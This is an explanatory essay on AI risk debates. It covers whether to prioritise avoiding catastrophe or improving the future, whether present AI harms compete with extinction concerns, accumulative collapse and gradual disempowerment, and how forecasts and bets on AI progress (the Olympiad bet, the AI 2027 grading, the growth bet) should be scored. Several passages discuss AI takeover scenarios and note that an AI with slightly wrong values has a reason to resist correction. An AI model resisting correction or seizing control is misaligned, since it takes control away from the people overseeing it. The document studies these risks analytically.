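Cotton-Barratt also thinks a weaker form of Dichotomy may be enough. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins that move the world away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These would count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The world government that reduces the future's value by 5% would be a rare exception.

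This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it is still a guess about the future. It also relies on a cut-off. A lock-in that leaves the world 9% as good counts as a catastrophe, while one that leaves it 30% as good might not, even though it destroys most of the future's value. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had earlier proposed defining existential risk by expected value, and introduced the term "existential hope" for the chance of something extremely good happening.

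Maxipok has a practical advantage too. One reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This is a good argument for using maxipok in a treaty, whether or not Dichotomy is true. It is a weaker argument against proposals that keep options open. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or a clause that makes a treaty on AI rights expire unless governments renew it, doesn't require anybody to agree on the ideal future.

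Another reader, responding to *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the argument, objected that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce the risk. Some think it is safest to stop AI development, and others to solve alignment before somebody careless builds a dangerous system. Not knowing which approach would work is a real difficulty, but it is at least as serious for anyone trying to improve the future in less drastic ways.

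### What would change for AI

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers a case in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and the future would then be worth 10% of the best one people could feasibly achieve. Removing all the risk would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of that best future. Making the future as good as feasible if humanity survives, with the risk unchanged, would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

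The first two rows of the table use his numbers, and the last two show what happens with more pessimistic views of survival.

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value of the future if people avoid it | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from perfecting the surviving futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 5% |

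Someone as worried about extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares would be near the bottom row, and could reject Dichotomy completely and still work only on survival. The definition of catastrophe also matters. If any future worth less than about 10% of the best one counted as an existential catastrophe, many of the futures in which MacAskill imagines humanity surviving would be catastrophes, and following maxipok would mean doing much of what he wants to do.

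These figures are the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that the quality of surviving futures may be hard to influence, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance. The same doubt came up repeatedly in a March 2025 debate on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism. *Existential choices debate week* describes people asking what anyone could do to make the future better.

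MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This is also a cutoff on a quantity that varies by degree, but it is low enough to include many decisions that have nothing to do with extinction.

For AI, rejecting Dichotomy would most change what counts as success. Keeping AI under human control may be nearly enough if Dichotomy is true, but if it is false, it also matters a great deal which humans are in control. A perfectly obedient AI could help a dictator stay in power forever. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour loses its value and whoever can pay for the most computing power gets the most intelligence. Its priorities therefore include preventing autocracy and improving the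 governance of projects that build superintelligence.

Alignment research would change as well. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends working on giving AI good values, in addition to control and corrigibility. It also recommends working out what rights AIs should have, if any. Trying to improve the future by giving AI good values could increase the risk of catastrophe, because an AI whose values are slightly wrong has a reason to resist correction.

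Governments could face a similar conflict over who builds AGI. Suppose a race between several companies has a 20% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and a single government project would cut this to 15% but concentrate power. The project is worthwhile only if it makes the futures without a takeover less than about 6% worse, because 0.80 divided by 0.85 is about 0.94. Nobody can estimate such a loss to within a few percent. People who disagree about the loss could still agree on slowing AI development, which could give them more time to make AI safe and to decide who should control it.

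## Do present harms and future catastrophe compete?

Many people describe AI policy as a fight between those who want to deal with harm AI is already doing, for example through biased hiring software, and those who want to prevent a future loss of control. Hearing about catastrophe doesn't seem to make the public care less about present harms, but the two concerns can still compete for money or for room in a law. This description also leaves out the possibility that present harms might add up to a catastrophe.

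### How the camps formed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of its sharpest critics also worked on the dangers of AI, but they thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored the harm AI companies were already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how this dispute made an older tension much more visible.

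The debate has two stereotyped camps, Ethics and Alignment. The typical member of Ethics supposedly worries about inequality and mistreated workers, blames social causes and thinks recent AI progress is mostly hype. The typical member of Alignment supposedly worries about extinction, sees the risk as a technical problem and believes the claims about AI progress. Ethics accuses Alignment of diverting money and officials' attention from people AI is hurting now, and of helping companies by making their products sound powerful. Alignment replies that it is pointless to fix biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable AI.

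The usual labels for these concerns, "near-term" and "long-term", describe them poorly. Bias will still be a problem decades from now, and Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Bristow and colleagues also find that the two groups agree on a lot. Both think technology companies take their responsibilities too lightly, and both support many of the same regulations. One of their deepest disagreements is over how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think that is practically impossible will see money spent on preventing it as wasted.

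To show that opinion doesn't divide neatly into two camps, Bristow and colleagues list questions on which people disagree, such as whether open-source models are dangerous and whether AI will soon do most economically useful work. They name groups that fit neither stereotype, including security professionals and the "e/acc" movement, which wants to speed AI up. They also reproduce several informal maps of opinion, some from social media, but know of no comprehensive one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone could still fall into two groups if people's answers to one question strongly predict their answers to the rest. Finding out would require asking a large sample of people in the field the same questions.

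Co-authorship data suggest that AI safety and ethics researchers are only partly divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers into safety, ethics or a mixture. They report that 83% of co-authorship links stayed within one side. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, so neither label fits about half of the regular researchers. There is a gap between the others, but it is fairly modest. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher on each side, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

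### From small harms to collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that present harms and future catastrophe are separate concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harm from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) goes further and distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence destroys humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

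Her causal account borrows from systems analysis, which researchers also use to study financial crises and climate tipping points. First, an AI causes a local disturbance, such as a trading error. The disturbance spreads to whatever depends on that system. Other systems build on the faulty result, and their reactions feed back and worsen the damage. Eventually the whole network reaches a tipping point, where a small push can change it completely. A superintelligence could start this process alone and reach every part of society. On the accumulative route, many ordinary AI systems each damage their own part, and the damage combines.

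Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust the news can't agree on what is happening, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

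Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, so it isn't obvious why this collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that disruption spreads, but economies recovered from it, so it doesn't support the claim that the damage would last.

### Two routes or one scale?

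Kasirzadeh allows that there may be other routes, but "decisive or accumulative" could still become another binary. Her two routes may be ends of a scale, as a model with made-up numbers illustrates. In the model, a healthy society can absorb any shock of up to 100 units. Shocks arrive once a year and average 10 units, with larger ones exponentially rarer. The yearly chance of collapse is about 0.005%. If accumulated harm lowers the limit to 50, the chance rises to 0.7%, and at a limit of 20 it is 14%. An attack of 150 units by a superintelligence would destroy society at any of these limits.

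A collapse therefore depends on both the size of the shock and the strength of the society it hits, and many plausible disasters lie between the extremes. Kasirzadeh's example, a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, is one of them because it would be a severe shock even to a healthy society. Reducing present harms would help a great deal against moderate shocks, but not against the attack of 150.

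*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead describes gradual loss of control along several dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or many cause it, and whether its effects are linear. This separates more of the relevant variables, though most of the dimensions are also binary.

### Losing influence without a collapse

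Catastrophe may not require a final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments currently need people. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of national output, and consumer spending for about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments look after citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

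If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all work, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. Wages will shrink, and people's spending will have less influence on what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to please voters, much as some oil-rich states depend little on theirs. Replacing soldiers with machines may also remove a check on the government, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

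At first, people might be richer than ever while their share of economic and political influence falls, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't meet their basic needs. The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but this would make people dependent on the state at a time when it was ceasing to need them.

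People as a whole could lose control even if each AI did what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough to prevent it. There could still be a point of no return, but people might recognise it only afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track measures such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both gradual accounts treat society as passive and include only feedback that makes matters worse. In the model above, if harm lowers the limit by 3 units a year and repairs raise it by 1, the limit falls from 100 to 50 in 25 years. If people respond by increasing repairs to 3 units a year, the limit stays at 100. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries but expects fragility to increase overall.

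Jedlička's examples of resistance range from the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Society's response could also be sudden, even if technology changes smoothly. Fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, just as customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

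Resistance probably works best early, because a general strike that would be devastating when people do 90% of the work would be only a nuisance when they do 5%. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make later protests much harder. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will act while the economy still depends on their work.

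### Does one worry crowd out the other?

In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". One version of this complaint is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument and suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

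Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

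The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The first two rows use a five-point scale and the others a ten-point scale.

| Rating | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | −0.42 | +0.11 |

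Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would look significant by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 were clearly significant. The −0.42, which is the best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed the threshold. It didn't recur in the larger repeat, whose result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

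This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. Years of coverage might have a different effect. People who want the public to act may do better by talking about harms that affect everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They found that concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

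The experiments can't show what happens to funding or legislation, because participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten without having to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show what institutions put on their agendas.

Evidence from 2023 on whether the two compete is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But at the British government's AI summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what funders and governments would have done if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

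People also easily confuse a smaller share with a smaller amount. Suppose an agency spends $8 million on present harms and $2 million on catastrophic risks, and growing alarm then raises the share for catastrophic risks from 20% to 40%. If the total stays at $10 million, work on present harms loses $2 million. If the same alarm raises the total to $15 million, that work gains $1 million. It loses money only if the total grows by less than a third.

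### One budget or one bill

Kasirzadeh recommends a different remedy for each route to catastrophe. For the decisive route, she wants central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and emergency plans. For the accumulative route, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two, but a legislature that can fund only one must decide which danger is more urgent.

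Some measures, such as a duty to report serious incidents, could help with both present harms and future catastrophe. Others address one or the other. A law that covers only large developers, as New York's does, won't reach a small firm whose hiring software rejects people because of their race, and auditing that software won't stop an AI takeover.

Legislators also shouldn't base funding for work on present harms solely on how much those harms could contribute to collapse. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Software that wrongly refuses benefits to a few thousand disabled people will probably never cause civilisation to collapse, but those people still need the money.

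A remedy for one danger can make another worse. Training AI to be more obedient reduces the risk of an AI takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials that never challenge authority would appeal to governments that want more control. A bill to prevent a takeover could therefore speed up disempowerment unless it also limits how far governments can replace people with AI in the police, the army and the courts.

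## What bets and forecasts have settled

Several forecasts about AI can now be checked, and most people expected slower progress than occurred. The results are much weaker evidence about whether AI will improve in a jump, because Yudkowsky and the gradualists seldom gave different probabilities to anything that has happened so far.

### When a result favours one view

A result, however dramatic, can favour one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose Ann gave an event a 60% chance and Ben gave it 20%. If the event happens, the result favours Ann by 60 to 20, or 3 to 1, and somebody who had trusted them equally should now put 75% of that trust in Ann. If it doesn't happen, the result favours Ben by 80 to 40, or 2 to 1.

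Forecasters often convert these ratios into bits, one for each doubling, so they can add up the results of several independent forecasts. A ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit, and 8 to 1 is three bits.

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance beats one who gave it 5% by 4 to 1, even though both thought it was unlikely.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question they disagreed on that would be resolved fairly soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal at least a 16% chance, which they later treated as exactly 16%.

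OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A betting market on the question paid out as a yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, which is one bit of evidence. Had no AI won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit.

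Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and some bystanders did better than either. The table compares each forecast with Christiano's.

| Forecast | Chance of gold | Bits gained on Christiano because AI won gold | Bits it would have lost to him otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| A commenter on the post | 30% | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| The betting market, early on | 40% | 2.3 | 0.62 |

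Christiano first wrote that people who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, which would turn equal trust into roughly 51% for Yudkowsky and 49% for Christiano. Christiano largely agreed. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours, so the bet tested that brief thinking as well as their general views of AI.

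He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. On those numbers, he must have thought a gold medal more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff (about 13%) as in one that wasn't (about 6%). He reasoned that a surprise win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the slow growth in model size does. He would also count it as some support for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

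But Christiano warned that the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many companies compete. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and a burst of new effort could produce a surprise without any change in how AI works. This is the main reason to read the result as evidence about pace.

A medal is also a noisy measure of ability. Solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, and the bet gave AI four attempts. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition pointed out that five of the six problems in 2015 were the kinds that might suit a specialised program. Such a program might have scored 35 points out of 42 without coming close to solving the sixth.

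Progress before and after the gold medal looks fairly gradual. AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems had perfect scores in July 2026. Someone who recorded only "gold" or "no gold" would see a single jump. To test whether progress was abrupt, Yudkowsky and Christiano would have had to bet on the size of the steps, such as whether any model would arrive more than two years ahead of its trend.

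### Published changes of mind

Yudkowsky has long argued that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds. He now says he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently "village idiot" to apparently "Einstein". He didn't withdraw his claim that a vast range of ability lies above Einstein. One commenter doubted that "village idiot" was a sensible description of current AI.

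This still counts in the gradualists' favor, because researchers have had years to study systems of roughly human ability. But it doesn't show how quickly AI will go from Einstein's level to far beyond it, the stage that worries Yudkowsky most.

Christiano has moved in the other direction, at least nominally. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, which he defines by how quickly world output doubles, from 30% to 40–50%. However, he added that nearly all of this probability was now on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability of a very abrupt change had fallen from perhaps 10–20% to below 10%.

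He had become more confident that the takeoff would be somewhere in the middle, which is where the dividing line in his definition happens to fall. Anyone who heard only the first number would wrongly think he was moving toward Yudkowsky's view.

People disagree about whether the takeoff has started. One commenter argued that it hasn't, because world output shows no sign of doubling, so nobody has had much chance to observe whether it is slow. Another thought it had begun under conditions nobody modelled, with systems of uneven abilities that speed up programming and mathematics without being AGI. The first replied that Christiano had expected powerful AI to arrive in a world already in upheaval, so he should call the takeoff fast if it is under way in a world this ordinary.

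Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is similarly disputed. Cotra notes that the company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but she thinks it already has. Both are applying a cutoff to something that grew gradually, and a start date for the takeoff would be useful mainly for settling bets.

### A bet on explosive growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet, agreed in August 2026, that can be checked against official statistics. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person has grown by at least 15% within a year. Benjamin Moll, an economist, and Andrew Ho win otherwise.

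| Expects explosive growth | Stake | Opponent | Opponent's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of explosive growth is 20%, because 20% of $240,000 and 80% of $60,000 are both $48,000.

The parties measure growth from the highest output per person reached at least a year earlier, so that a recovery doesn't count as a boom. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and then returned to 98, it would have grown by 15.3% while still being lower than before. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics some day include AI systems in the population. If the measured growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's third estimate. They adjust the stakes for inflation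 but hold no money in escrow, so the bet depends on their reputations. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to charity.

The 20% is the probability implied by the bet's odds, and neither side has to believe it. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher, and Moll's side thinks it is lower. An extra $100,000 may also matter less to someone in an explosively growing economy, so people betting on explosive growth could want better odds than their beliefs alone would require.

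This bet separates people who expect AI to transform the economy soon from people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect adoption to take decades. Suppose someone in the first group gives explosive growth a 50% chance and someone in the second gives it 2%. Explosive growth would then favour the first view by 25 to 1, or 4.6 bits, and its absence would favour the second by about 2 to 1. Either result would be at least as informative as the Olympiad medal.

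The bet is a poor test of whether a takeoff is sharp or smooth. In Christiano's slow takeoff, output doubles in four years, or grows by about 19% a year, which would probably trigger the bet if the United States shared in that growth. But if people survived to publish the statistics, a sharp takeoff could trigger it too.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed a bet on economic growth. Yudkowsky had said that the world economy seemed more likely to double in four years, before the world ends, in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years with growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that it was hard to see how Yudkowsky could collect before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when the money wouldn't be much use to him.

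### Two questions, seventy years apart

Scoring a forecast also requires knowing what the forecaster believed, and for many experts this depends on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, published in 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, but it was 2116 when AI Impacts asked about machines being able to take over every occupation entirely.

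Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* offers two explanations for the gap between researchers' forecasts for tasks and for jobs. The researchers may have been thinking of jobs in which people strongly prefer a human, such as priest or artist, or they may not have thought about the question very carefully. The commenter leans towards the second explanation, because the same researchers gave about a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would follow once AI could do all tasks.

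If machines passed both milestones in 2060, the researchers' median forecast would be 13 years too early on one question and 56 years too late on the other. Whether they had underestimated AI would depend on which answer we scored. A journalist can likewise support almost any story about expert opinion by choosing which question to report.

*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) argues that most debates about AGI dates are about definitions. Different definitions explain much of the disagreement, but people who share one can still disagree. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition and the same model to forecast when AI would become so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. Their median dates were November 2027 and January 2030.

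### What panels of forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting world events. The latest round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, over the previous nine months, both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact. The panel also forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

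Forecasters with a good record on elections and wars may not do as well on AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, by his own account. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and Todd thinks their forecasts would have done well if "in six months" were read as "in six to eighteen months". Eighteen months is a short record, though, and company heads who always predict rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid.

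The institute's earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 forecasters, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%, a gap of nearly eight bits. Moving a sceptic to the worried group's position would take about eight independent results like the Olympiad medal, all pointing the same way.

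The two groups looked together for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. They were much closer when the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of what looked like a yes-or-no dispute about whether AI is dangerous was a dispute about when the harm would come and how bad it would be. The results also suggest that short-term bets won't settle the matter for most people, because neither side's worldview implies much about what will happen before 2030.

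### Grading "AI 2027"

Scenarios contain more predictions to check than a single bet does. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI's progress month by month, up to a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The takeoff in that scenario starts about 21 months after the scenario's publication and ends after 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project regraded the scenario in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and the table draws on both gradings.

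| Measure | The scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
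| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |

The score on the software test had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were also too optimistic about the test. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting only about half of what the companies earned.

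The grades in the table depend partly on judgment. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the project's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project published, because the published graph contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The project averaged by category and got 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and it didn't want that subject to dominate.

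By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%. The project had dropped some old predictions by then, including the slow test scores from mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. The least accurate prediction was about public interest in AI, which a survey showed as flat, though the forecasters suspected they had chosen the wrong survey.

After METR's findings at Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. The evidence would now favour a rival model that had given it a 20% chance over theirs by at least 5 to 1. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong and are still working out why.

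They could also be reacting too strongly to one estimate. METR says that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that it wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But the project's forecasts have moved in both directions, which is a good sign, because a forecaster who always revises in the same direction should have done so sooner. Its timelines grew longer during 2025. Then, the following spring, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

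One reader objected that the scenario combines two stories, one in which AI progresses normally until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The reader argued that being right about the first doesn't make the second more likely. By the likelihood-ratio rule, this objection is mostly correct. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology could also have predicted rising revenue and clumsy agents, so most rows of the table barely help distinguish the two views. The speed-up in research is an exception, because people who doubt that AI can drive its own progress would have given it a low probability.

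### Forecasts that are not yet due

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AIs pursuing their own goals would be in control and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports him saying that developments over the previous three to six months were roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

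Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). According to Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also sees a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If a takeover requires such an AI, these figures imply that he sees a roughly 30% chance of it taking over within the year if it is built.

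Christiano can make this forecast and remain a gradualist, since a smooth takeoff can still be quick.

The three-year forecast will be hard to score. Suppose a sceptic gives a takeover within three years a 1% chance. If none has happened by November 2029, the result will favour the sceptic over the forecast by 99 to 50, which is about one bit of evidence. A first year without a takeover would provide only about a seventh of a bit. If a takeover does happen, probably no one will be scoring forecasts. The three-year figure also applies only if the companies don't act, and people will disagree about what counts as acting. Christiano wants them to stop improving their algorithms, whereas Anthropic has so far paused only the general release of new advanced models.

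Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and an important one can be tested soon. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a similar milestone around 2050. If a typical panellist gives it a 5% chance of arriving before 2028, its arrival by then would be 10 to 1 evidence in favour of a forecaster who said 50%, and its absence would be about 2 to 1 evidence in favour of the panellist. The panel answered before METR published its findings, so its forecast may have changed since. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though they urge companies and governments to do so. If that happens, the absence of such AI at the end of 2027 won't show whose forecast was right.
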